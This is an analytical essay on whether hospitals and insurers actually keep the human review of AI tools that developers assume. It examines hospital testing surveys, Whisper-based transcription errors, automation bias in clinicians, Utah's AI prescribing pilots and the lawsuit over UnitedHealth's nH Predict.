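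AI use has since grown quickly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed 2,203 hospitals from the 2025 AHA survey and found that 81% used some form of AI and 77% used generative AI, which produces new text or images. The share with generative AI built into the EHR rose from about 32% to 61% in a year. The study covers adoption and not testing, so it can't show whether testing kept up.

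Nurses describe hospitals' oversight of AI differently from the managers who fill in surveys. In *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Wells and Park (2026) drew on focus groups with nurses and on industry and news sources. They write that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools, without guidance on who is responsible when a tool makes an error. In the AHA survey, by contrast, 74% of hospitals said that several people or committees were accountable for evaluating models, and only 3% said that none of those listed was. Both accounts could be true, because a hospital can have accountable committees that its nurses haven't heard of. Focus groups can't show how common that is. Wells and Park cite a nurses' union press release and a magazine article for the claim about untested tools.

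### Whether cost explains the gaps

The most concrete figure for how much work it takes to check AI models comes from Stanford Health Care. Its chief data scientist, Nigam Shah, told KFF Health News that auditing two models for fairness and reliability took 115 hours of work over eight to ten months.

The work comes to about 58 hours per model, less than the article's headline about needing "a lot of expensive humans" might suggest. Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals using AI had an average of 9.4 of the 16 uses on the survey's list. If each use meant one model and one audit a year, the total would be about 540 hours, or a quarter of a full-time job. At an assumed $100 an hour, this would cost $54,000 a year, which a large hospital could afford.

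The estimate is probably too low, because it covers a yearly audit rather than continuous monitoring, and because Stanford already had data scientists and usable data. Comparing products takes even more work. When researchers at Yale evaluated six systems that warn of deteriorating patients, they ran the data on a supercomputer for several days. A rural hospital with 20 beds may have nobody who can do this work, and it can't easily hire a data scientist for a quarter of their time.

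The survey results partly fit a budget explanation. Nong's team found more local testing at hospitals with higher operating margins. They suggested that hospitals might skip testing because of its cost, because they lack the financial incentive or technical capacity, because they believe nobody requires it, or because they underestimate the harm. These reasons are unconfirmed, since the AHA did not ask hospitals why they hadn't tested.

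Expertise explains much of the same pattern. Nong's team think hospitals that build models test more because building and testing take similar skills. Money and expertise are hard to separate, since a hospital with a healthy margin can hire people who know how to test, and membership of a large system brings both.

Other results fit neither explanation well. Hospitals were less likely to test models used for billing or outpatient follow-up than models used to predict risks for inpatients. The researchers suspect that hospitals wrongly see administrative tools as low-risk. For-profit hospitals reported the most testing of any group, although one might expect them to cut it the most. That result rests on 222 hospitals, and the share of them using self-developed models fell from 83% to 43% in one year, which is odd. A few large chains answering for all their hospitals could explain both the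 drop and the high testing rates.

Money seems to help hospitals buy AI. Everson and colleagues compared hospitals already using generative AI with those planning to start within a year. Hospitals in the top fifth for operating margin were 5.9 percentage points more likely to be current users. Hospitals that ran all three checks on most of their predictive models were 12.1 points less likely to be current users than those that ran only one, perhaps because they wanted more evidence first. The study covers a single point in time, so it can't show that caution caused the delay, but it gives developers little reason to assume that their first customers will be the best at testing.

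The surveys don't identify a hospital that cut an AI testing programme to save money. Untested models show that a safeguard is missing, but not that a hospital once had it and removed it. Hughes (2026), in *Trinity Health to lay off 557 IT workers*, reports a closer case. Trinity, a non-profit health system, said financial pressures and increasingly complex technology were driving it to outsource some technology jobs. IT staff are among those accountable for evaluating AI at 41% of hospitals in the AHA survey. But Hughes does not say that any of the 557 workers monitored AI, and the outside firm might do the work as well or better.

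Offering hospitals free technical help could help show why some leave their AI models untested. Nong pointed to the regional centres that the federal government once set up to help medical facilities adopt EHRs. If hospitals with access to such help still didn't test their models, a lack of money or skills would not be a good explanation. It would be more likely that they don't test because nobody requires it.

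### Twelve studies that report no oversight

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors during development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. Yesil, a doctor who writes about medical AI, concluded that human oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live".

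The review alone can't support that conclusion. Researchers often write up a deployment around the time it starts, before there is much later oversight to describe, and the staff who run a system for years may never publish anything. Another review, *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that studies report the involvement of clinical staff inconsistently and often selectively, which frequently hid how long it continued.

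Suppose half of all deployments kept formal oversight going, but only one in five of those mentioned it in print. Each study would have a 10% chance of mentioning it, and the chance that none of 12 independent studies would mention it is 0.9^12, or 28%. Even if every study had reported whether oversight continued, finding none in 12 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 22%, at 95% confidence.

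These 12 studies don't report whether clinicians go on overseeing a system, so a developer who assumes that they do can't cite the studies as evidence in a safety case. The developer would need records from the hospitals, such as minutes of review meetings or a log of the times someone suspended a model.

### Montefiore and Mercy Health

Two disputes in 2026 concerned hospitals that replaced staff with software. In July, Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx laid off 12 utilization review nurses, according to TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026). These nurses use patients' records to show insurers that care was medically necessary, so that insurers will pay for it. The New York State Nurses Association attributes the layoffs to AI software from Datavant.

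The union says the layoffs violate a three-year contract with protections against AI that its members had won months earlier, after a 41-day strike. Marilyn Shuler, one of the 12, said she and her colleagues returned from the strike to find their workflows changed without explanation, and that notices followed about three months later. She said the job often involved complex discussions of medication changes and discharge plans, which AI would struggle to handle. Montefiore describes the software as a nonclinical program that helps with paperwork. Joe Solmonese, a senior vice-president, called the union's claims "inaccurate and misleading" and said the hospital invests in technology to give patients the best care. *National Day of Action set for Sept. 4 to protest AI takeover* (2026) describes a national day of action, for which opponents planned a protest at the hospital on September 4.

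The nurses at Montefiore were doing the work themselves, and nothing in the reports suggests that their job was to check an AI's output. The layoffs therefore don't show a hospital dropping a safeguard that Datavant had assumed, unless Datavant expected trained nurses to review what its software sends to insurers. The reports don't cover whether it did, or who reviews that output now. Montefiore also has its own reason to keep the quality up, because it may lose the payment when an insurer rejects a badly argued case. In the simple model's terms, it bears a fairly large share of the harm. Patients could still suffer if insurers refuse to cover further treatment.

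At Mercy Health-Springfield Regional Medical Center in Ohio, telemetry technicians do work that is closer to a safeguard. They watch patients' heart rhythms on monitors and alert the bedside staff in an emergency. In November, *Community Outraged When Hospital Moves to Automate Healthcare Jobs With AI* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that the hospital would replace dozens of them. Mercy Health says it is upgrading its monitoring technology to bring critical information "closer to the bedside". Its statement does not mention AI, so it is unclear how much of the new system, if any, is AI.

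The union there, SEIU District 1199, said it was meeting administrators to decide next steps for the affected workers. Wilkins does not report any claim by the union that the hospital has broken a contract or harmed a patient. The article warns of more false alarms for nurses, greater exposure to internet outages and cyberattacks, and automation bias. These are general risks of automating the job that nobody has yet observed in Springfield. If the new system sends alarms straight to nurses, they will have to sort them as technicians did, on top of their other work. A missed alarm would harm the patient first and the hospital only later, if at all, so the hospital has less financial reason to be careful than Montefiore does.

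Neither hospital has said it acted to save money, although cutting posts normally lowers the wage bill. The reports on the two disputes contain no measured outcomes. For Montefiore, the useful figures would be the share of claims that insurers deny and how many of those denials the hospital overturns, before and after July. For Springfield, they would be the time from a dangerous heart rhythm to a nurse's arrival and the number of unanswered alarms. The Springfield technicians had yet to leave when Wilkins wrote, so the hospital could still measure their performance before replacing them.

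## Clinicians checking AI-written notes and advice

Hospitals can test a prediction model once and then monitor it, but when AI writes up appointments or recommends treatment, a clinician also has to check each output. Hospitals often buy these tools to save clinicians time, and careful checking reduces that saving.

### Whisper in the consulting room

In September 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-to-text model, under a licence that lets anyone download it and build it into a product. In the model card, OpenAI recommends against using Whisper in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts", strongly urges people to test it in their own setting before deploying it, and warns that transcripts may include words nobody spoke. OpenAI also concedes there that it can't restrict a released model to its intended uses, so nothing enforced these written assumptions.

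Companies built medical products on Whisper anyway. Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported in the Associated Press article *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* that over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based tool from Nabla. Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million medical visits. The company knew that Whisper could invent text and said it was addressing the problem. It's debatable whether Nabla went against OpenAI's advice, since writing up a visit is not itself a medical decision, but the next doctor to treat the patient may make decisions based on the note.

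*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often Whisper invents text. In April and May 2023, the researchers ran 13,140 recordings, averaging ten seconds each, through Whisper and compared the results with human transcripts. Whisper invented text in 1.4% of the recordings. The researchers classed 38% of the invented passages as harmful, for example because they added violence, a false illness or a made-up relative. In one recording, the speaker said that someone had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, and Whisper added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller". Schellmann worked on both the news report and the study, so the two are not independent of each other.

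The recordings were of interviews, not medical appointments. People retold fairy tales, described pictures or talked about their lives, and some of them had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of the others. It did so more often in recordings with longer silences, which could matter in medicine because doctors and patients often fall silent during an examination.

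If the 1.4% rate applied to every ten seconds of a ten-minute appointment, 57% of transcripts would contain at least one invention. The rate for Nabla's tool may well have been much lower, because Nabla had tuned the model on medical language and OpenAI improved Whisper in late 2023. When Koenecke's team reran the 187 recordings that had led to inventions, only 12 still did. Silence has remained a weakness, though. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which a later version produced text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech.

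Nabla may also have had alternatives to Whisper. Speech services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies added no invented text when transcribing the same 187 recordings. The researchers had picked those recordings because Whisper failed on them, which favours the other services, but the gap is still large.

### Checking a note without the recording

Nabla required clinicians to "quickly edit and approve" each note, in Burke and Schellmann's words, and said even this requirement could change. It also erased the original audio for "data safety reasons", according to its chief technology officer, Martin Raison.

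Suppose a patient says she takes 15 milligrams of a drug, and the note lists 50. A doctor with the recording can check by replaying ten seconds of it. Without it, the doctor has to rely on memory, perhaps after seeing several other patients, or phone the patient. Memory is good enough to catch "hyperactivated antibiotics", which Whisper made up in one transcript, because no such drug exists. It's much less reliable for catching a wrong but plausible dose, or a symptom that the draft left out. In the simple model of review, deleting the audio raises τ because each error takes longer to find, and some errors become impossible to find.

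Deleting the audio also rules out the most direct form of monitoring. Koenecke's team could count invented passages only because they had the audio, and a hospital that wanted to know its tool's error rate would need recordings of at least a sample of visits. Counting clinicians' corrections instead would miss errors that nobody noticed. If clinicians stopped reading the drafts, the count would fall to zero and the tool would appear to make no errors.

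The privacy argument for erasing audio is serious. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told the Associated Press that she had refused to let her child's health network share a recording of an appointment with outside companies. A hospital could respect patients' privacy and still allow audits by asking a small share of patients for permission to keep their recordings for a few weeks.

Burke and Schellmann don't link the deletion to cost, so their account isn't evidence that a deployer cut a safeguard to save money. They also couldn't determine how the errors affected patients, because appointments are confidential.

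### How much time a draft saves

Researchers have run randomised trials of AI tools that listen to an appointment and draft the note. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) assigned 238 doctors at UCLA's health system to Nabla's tool, Microsoft's tool or neither. Doctors with Nabla's tool spent 9.5% less time on notes than those with neither, while Microsoft's made no significant difference. The doctors used the tools in only about a third of their visits, so the saving on each drafted note may have been larger. They also reported that the drafts occasionally contained clinically significant mistakes.

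To see why checking and saving time conflict, take a doctor with 20 appointments a day, each lasting 15 minutes, and suppose that writing a note from scratch takes 5 minutes. The times in this table are illustrative:

| How the doctor checks the draft | Minutes per note | Minutes saved per day |
|---|---|---|
| Skims it | 0.5 | 90 |
| Reads it carefully and compares it with memory | 2 | 60 |
| Listens to the whole recording at double speed | 7.5 | −50 |

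A complete check takes longer than writing the note, so the tool can save time only if the doctor leaves some of the note unchecked. Recordings are therefore useful mainly for settling doubts and auditing samples. Moving from careful reading to skimming frees another half hour a day, enough for two more appointments. If the employer books those appointments, the doctor can't go back to careful reading without running late, and still signs every note but reviews it in name only.

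The UCLA result suggests that employers may have little time to reclaim. A saving of 9.5% on a five-minute note is 28 seconds, or about nine and a half minutes over 20 notes, which is less than one appointment. Shorter appointments or higher daily targets soon after a hospital installed such a tool would be much better evidence of cost pressure than the size of the saving.

Fluent writing also makes drafts harder to check than their length suggests. A language model's mistakes tend to appear in sensible sentences, whereas a misheard word in older dictation often produced obvious nonsense. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style as a sign that its answers were accurate.

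### What reviewers catch

Experiments on medical advice show how many errors qualified reviewers can miss. The review article *Augmentation or erosion* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays). Each image came with a suggested score on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer, which the radiologists believed a new AI product had produced. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

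| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group read fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. If radiologists in practice behave the same way, a safety case that assumes "a qualified radiologist will review the output" would greatly overestimate how many errors that review catches.

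These results may not carry over to hospitals. The experimenters made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, far more than a hospital should see from a product in use, and no patient's health depended on the answers. The table also compares radiologists given wrong suggestions with those given right ones, not with radiologists working alone, so part of the drop may come from losing helpful suggestions rather than from being misled. A rating one step off on the scale also doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer.

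*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy significantly below baseline, while correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely. The tenfold figure probably refers to odds, because probability can rise tenfold only if people start out right 10% of the time or less, which would be very low for professionals.

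The same review reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify, and a drafted note is harder to verify once the recording is gone. It also reports that asking the AI to explain itself doesn't reliably help, and sometimes makes people trust a wrong recommendation more. Trainees and non-specialists are more likely to agree with a wrong output, so a hospital that saves money by having junior staff check the notes can expect more missed errors, even if they spend just as long checking.

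Doctors can also err by ignoring good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial from 2024 in which 50 doctors worked through written cases, some with a language model and some with only their usual resources. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had the model evidently made little use of its abilities, so a hospital could not assume that their review improved the model's answers.

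These doctors had up to an hour for six cases and spent about nine minutes on each. A doctor approving notes between patients has much less time. None of these experiments varied the time allowed, so they can't show how many more errors get through when an employer cuts that time, which is the figure a developer would most need for a safety case.

Some evidence from real clinics suggests that doctors don't simply copy what an AI gives them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot for patients moving from primary care to a specialist. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't, and it did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in the history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment that doctors recorded.

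The researchers call this compelling evidence against direct copying. It is reassuring, but copying would be hard to detect if the chatbot's assessments resembled what doctors would have written anyway. The trial also didn't test how doctors react to wrong advice. A follow-up could plant a few errors in the chatbot's reports and have a second doctor catch any that the first missed before they affected care.

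### When a lighter check is enough

Breast screening provides the best evidence that a health service can cut human review safely. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial (Lång and colleagues, 2023), an AI first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read the lower-risk images and two read the highest-risk ones, with the AI marking suspicious areas.

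The first analysis covered about 80,000 women, randomly assigned to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 in the other group. The share of women with false alarms was the same in both groups.

The number of interval cancers, which come to light between screenings, is a better measure of what a system misses than the number of cancers it finds, because some of the extra cancers it finds might never have caused harm. In results reported in 2026, the trial's AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the other group had 1.76. The difference could be due to chance, but the lighter review was no worse by the standard the researchers had set in advance.

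The radiologists in MASAI also saw AI suggestions, so they could have shown the bias that Dratsch's team found. The trial probably protected patients because the AI was accurate, a person still read every image, and the highest-risk images got a second reading. The researchers also counted the cancers that screening missed. A hospital that stops reading AI-drafted notes carefully has no equivalent count, so it can't tell when it has cut too much checking.

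A hospital can also lose a layer of review by misunderstanding what a tool is for. In April 2022 the FDA wrote to healthcare providers about software that looks for blockages in the brain's large arteries, a cause of severe strokes. The FDA had cleared the software to flag suspicious scans so that a specialist would look at them sooner. It was concerned that some providers might not know this and might be relying on the software for diagnosis. It warned that a patient could have a blockage even if the software flagged nothing.

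Suppose 100 patients have a blockage and the software flags 90 of them. If doctors read every scan anyway, the other ten wait their normal turn and the software harms nobody. But if staff take the absence of a flag to mean that the arteries are clear, those ten may go untreated, even though the software's error rate is the same. The FDA said its concern was awareness, not savings, so better training might fix the problem, although an overstretched radiology department would have an obvious reason to accept the software's answer.

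### Utah's planned reduction of review

Utah explicitly plans to withdraw human review in stages. Since 2024, a state office has been able to temporarily waive certain rules so that companies can test AI under supervision. Nolla Health, both developer and deployer, is using such a waiver to let an AI issue initial prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

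The pilot is designed to be low-risk. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the pilot covers only adults, excludes severe acne and oral medicines, and limits the AI to treatment plans approved in advance. It will end on October 5, 2027.

Two other Utah pilots cover prescription renewals, which involve less diagnostic uncertainty but can involve much stronger drugs. Doctronic's AI renews 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Legion's AI must pass patients to a human if it detects signs such as suicidal thoughts or mania.

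| Pilot | Physician approves before the prescription goes out | Physician reviews every case afterwards | Final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla (acne) | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th patient | Weekly sample |
| Doctronic (renewals) | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | Random samples |
| Legion (renewals) | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random samples |

Reducing review in public stages is much better than letting it lapse, because the state can compare what a company does with what it promised. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), a reply to critics of the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce says the state receives detailed monthly reports and can change or cancel the pilot if the company misses safety benchmarks.

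The Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion's AI to reach a physician agreement rate above 98% on its first 250 requests and above 99% on the next 1,000. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases. A rate of 96% would not meet either of Legion's thresholds, although a disagreement about acne cream usually matters less than one about psychiatric medication.

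Agreement is a weak measure if the physician sees the AI's answer first. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI when they see its decision before forming their own. The state uses physicians' review of Legion's first 250 requests to decide whether less review is safe, and the company can pass with at most four objections. Suppose physicians working independently would object to 3% of renewals. Legion would then have a 13% chance of passing. If automation bias led physicians to approve half of the renewals they would otherwise object to, the chance would rise to 68%.

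The state could fix this cheaply by having physicians decide a random share of cases before they see the AI's answer. It could also plant some wrong prescriptions, as the RobotCorp team proposed to do with computer code, and count how many the physicians stop.

The first stage of Nolla's pilot is also too short to reveal rare errors. If one prescription in 200 were seriously wrong, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none in the first 100 patients. That chance would fall to 8% by the 500th patient, so the second stage is much more likely to reveal such errors, but by then physicians are finding them after the patient has received the prescription. That delay is probably acceptable for acne cream, but finding the mistake the next day might be too late with a drug that could interact dangerously with another.

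In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state objecting to the larger experiment, the Doctronic pilot. The letter, signed by 11 of the board's 14 members, called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately and complained, among other things, about how late the board had learned of the agreement. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a good answer in April, but the pilot is meant to remove this review, so the state will need a different answer when Doctronic reaches the final stage.

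The board also warned against letting financial motives override the duty to protect patients. The state replied that it had no stake in any company's profits, but this didn't address the companies' own financial motives. Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month. If a physician's time costs $150 an hour, two minutes of review use up a month's fee. Nolla might recover the cost from patients who subscribe for longer, but at that price it has a strong reason to want the first two stages to end on schedule. Its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, is also one of the physicians overseeing the pilot.

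Utah is extending the approach. Vaidya (2026) reported in October in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that the three newest pilots, including Nolla's, could eventually provide medicines and care plans without human review. Federal law may still prevent this. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission.

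## UnitedHealth's nH Predict and the promise of physician review

Utah can check whether physicians are reviewing an AI's prescriptions because the companies send it monthly reports. When an American health insurer stops paying for a patient's nursing care, the patient gets a letter and usually has to trust the insurer's claim that a clinician made the decision.

Patients and the estates of patients who have died are suing UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, over its Medicare Advantage plans. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for older people. The plaintiffs allege that software called nH Predict made decisions that UnitedHealth had promised to leave to clinicians. UnitedHealth denies this, and no court has yet ruled on the truth of the allegation.

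### A forecast of recovery

Patients who are too weak to go home from hospital often move to a skilled nursing facility, which provides nursing or therapy every day. nH Predict estimates how long such a patient will stay, how much therapy they will get, how far they will recover, how likely they are to return to hospital and what help they will need after leaving. According to the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), nH Predict compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients.

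naviHealth, the company that built nH Predict, began managing care after hospital stays for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019. UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in May 2020, for $2.5 billion, so one corporate group is now both developer and deployer. naviHealth has also worked for Humana, another large insurer, which faces a similar class action, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*.

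The written safeguard is in the Evidence of Coverage, the document that tells members what their plan pays for. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) quotes the passage at issue, which begins "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions". Under that passage, they are to base their decisions on whether the care is appropriate and whether the plan covers it.

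UnitedHealth made this promise to its customers about its own conduct, and some states now require a physician to decide denials. But the promise sets no minimum time for a decision and doesn't limit how heavily a clinician may rely on a forecast, so a physician who signed a denial after 20 seconds might still comply with its wording.

### What the plaintiffs allege

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. UnitedHealth paid for his care in a nursing facility from July 1 to July 20, then stopped, saying more days there were not medically necessary. His estate says that his physical therapist's notes still recorded weakness and paralysis, and that his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died in the facility a year later. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits the dates of coverage and says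 it doesn't know what the family paid. The estate's account of his case doesn't give the length of stay that nH Predict forecast, so it can't show that the forecast caused UnitedHealth to stop paying.

The most direct evidence that forecasts governed decisions comes from a 2023 investigation of nH Predict by the news outlet STAT. Citing STAT, the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth set targets to keep nursing stays within 1% of the forecast length, and disciplined or dismissed employees who deviated. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, writes that the target for 2023 appeared in naviHealth's internal documents. UnitedHealth denies the plaintiffs' allegation.

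The target makes more sense as an average across patients than as a limit for each one, because one per cent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. Suppose an employee has 50 patients whose forecasts add up to 1,000 days. The target would allow ten extra days in total. If one patient needed another two weeks, the employee would have to get others out before their forecast dates to compensate, even if every forecast had been reasonable.

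Such a target would be strong evidence of cost pressure, because the insurer pays for longer stays, but it would not prove that a physician denied a particular patient's care to meet it.

### Reversals on appeal are not an error rate

The plaintiffs accuse UnitedHealth of using a model that it knows "has a 90% error rate". They base this figure on their belief that over 90% of patients who challenge a denial, through the insurer's internal appeals or before an administrative law judge, get it reversed. UnitedHealth denies the allegation and says the figure appears to be for the whole Medicare Advantage market.

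Even if the figure were right for UnitedHealth, it would cover only the denials that patients appealed. Potter gives national figures for 2023, when Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests to approve care in advance. Patients appealed about 12% of these denials and won more than 80% of the appeals, so roughly 307,000 denials were reversed, or just under 10% of the total. Appeals alone can't establish how many of all the denials were wrong, because the share could be anywhere from about 10%, if every unchallenged denial was correct, to about 98%, if every one was wrong.

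People probably tend to appeal the denials that look most clearly wrong, so the reversal rate may overstate the true error rate. But a very sick patient with no family nearby may not appeal even an obvious mistake. The plaintiffs say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, but their source covers Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, not Medicare Advantage.

A reversal doesn't always mean the insurer made a mistake, either. The patient may submit records that the first reviewer never saw, or may have got worse since the denial. Glennette Kell, another plaintiff, won an appeal to an independent reviewer in September 2023, but two weeks later the same reviewer upheld a new denial. The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth usually gives up or agrees to pay when a case reaches a judge, to keep a higher body from examining its methods. If they are right, some reversals reflect legal tactics,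 which makes the reversal rate an even worse measure of error.

A denial can also be wrong when the forecast is right. nH Predict might correctly estimate that patients like Lokken leave after 19 days on average, but a physician could still be wrong to end his coverage on day 19 if Lokken was recovering more slowly than most.

The appeal figures are more useful for understanding the insurer's incentives. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses to pay for $10,000 of care. At the national rates Potter gives, it would later have to pay in about one case in ten, so it would keep about $9,000 on average. An insurer can therefore profit when review misses a wrongful denial, whereas in the simple model of review every missed error is a loss to the deployer.

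The insurer does have one financial reason not to send patients home too early, since it may have to pay for another hospital stay. The plaintiffs say Carol Clemens went home in January 2024 after UnitedHealth ended her coverage, fell three days later and spent more than two weeks in hospital with a brain bleed.

### Denial rates before and after 2019

In October 2024, the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a report on how Medicare Advantage insurers refuse care after hospital stays. The Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) cites the report's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022.

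The rise is large and followed the arrival of naviHealth and its software, but other things changed too. When naviHealth took over the work from UnitedHealth in July 2019, it brought its own staff and procedures as well as its forecasts. The pandemic then changed which patients needed care and where they could get it. The 2019 figure is also an imperfect baseline, because naviHealth was already doing the work for half of that year.

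The Senate staff report covers more than nH Predict. UnitedHealth points out that it also discusses a model for approving requests automatically, a system for managing home care and a proposed tool to flag denials that patients were likely to appeal. The appeals tool would be worrying if the company had used it to decide whom to deny, but UnitedHealth describes it only as a proposal and says it is not part of the lawsuit.

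Comparing denials across types of facility could help separate the software's effect from other causes. UnitedHealth says it did not design nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals and doesn't use it there. If denials rose just as fast in rehabilitation hospitals as in skilled nursing facilities, the forecasts were probably not the main cause. If denials rose only in nursing facilities, the plaintiffs' explanation would be much more plausible.

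Some of the additional denials may also have been correct. UnitedHealth argues that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly so private plans could control costs, and that federal officials accept this kind of review as a way to reduce unnecessary care. The denial rate doesn't show whether patients lost needed therapy or could have recovered just as well at home.

### UnitedHealth's account of the process

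UnitedHealth's February 2026 memorandum came with sworn declarations from managers at naviHealth. They describe a process for patients already in a nursing facility that works like this:

1. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, uses the forecast to plan the patient's discharge, for instance by arranging home care or ordering safety equipment.
2. The coordinator also uses it to help choose a date for reviewing whether the patient still qualifies for coverage.
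3. On that date the coordinator collects the facility's records and either approves more days or refers the case to a physician, called a medical director.
4. The medical director compares the patient's records with Medicare's criteria and decides.

naviHealth has about 2,000 staff who can approve care but not deny it. About 460 of them handle requests before a patient enters a facility and 1,500 handle continuing stays. Only the medical directors can deny. There are about 122 of them, counted as full-time posts, and each has eight to twelve weeks of training. UnitedHealth says they don't rely on nH Predict to deny care. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, told Becker’s, in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, that claims to the contrary are "false".

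This design is sensible in principle because it reserves physicians' time for decisions that could deprive a patient of care. The declarations are better evidence than a press statement because the managers signed them under penalty of perjury. But they are one side's evidence, and they describe how the process should work without giving figures on how it works in practice.

The forecast can matter even if physicians make every denial. Suppose two patients are recovering equally fast, but nH Predict forecasts a 14-day stay for one and a 21-day stay for the other. If coordinators schedule reviews near the forecast date, the first patient has to justify staying longer a week before the second does. UnitedHealth says that coordinators set the schedule using their own clinical judgement. Its records could show how closely review dates follow the forecasts.

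UnitedHealth also disclosed that from 2019, when staff referred a request for admission to a medical director, they ran an nH Predict report as part of the referral. naviHealth stopped this in May 2023, two months after STAT's first article on the software. The declaration doesn't explain the change or describe what the medical directors did with the reports. UnitedHealth says the directors never relied on the reports to deny care. But if they read the forecast before forming their own view, automation bias could have affected their decisions.

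### Telling real review from nominal review

UnitedHealth has given the plaintiffs the names of the medical directors who reviewed their cases. If those records are accurate, a physician was involved in each case, and the remaining question is what the physician did.

A useful first step is to estimate how many cases each physician handles. UnitedHealth's filing doesn't include this number, but the staffing figures allow a rough calculation. The table assumes that 2,000 coordinators refer cases to 122 physicians, who spend eight hours a day solely on those cases.

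| Cases each coordinator refers per day | Cases per physician per day | Minutes per case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 59 |
| 1 | 16 | 29 |
| 2 | 33 | 15 |
| 5 | 82 | 6 |

Half an hour is probably enough to read a patient's recent notes and compare them with Medicare's criteria. Six minutes might be enough for a simple case, but not for a patient with several illnesses and conflicting reports from therapists. The 122 physicians could therefore be providing real or nominal review, depending on how long they spend on each case, which the public doesn't know. Time stamps on individual cases would be more informative than an average, which would hide variation.

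Override rates are harder to interpret, because a low rate has more than one possible explanation. If medical directors approved care in 30% of the cases that coordinators referred to them, they would clearly be making their own decisions. But a rate of 1% might mean that they were rubber-stamping denials, or that coordinators were referring only cases that plainly didn't qualify for coverage. UnitedHealth could check by having a second group of physicians review a sample of the cases, without seeing the forecast or the first decision, and counting how often the two decisions differed.

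The removal of the forecasts from referrals in May 2023 offers another way to test whether the medical directors had ignored them. A sudden fall that month in how often the directors denied admission would suggest that the forecasts had mattered. No change would support UnitedHealth, although it could also mean that physicians had learned what the software usually forecast.

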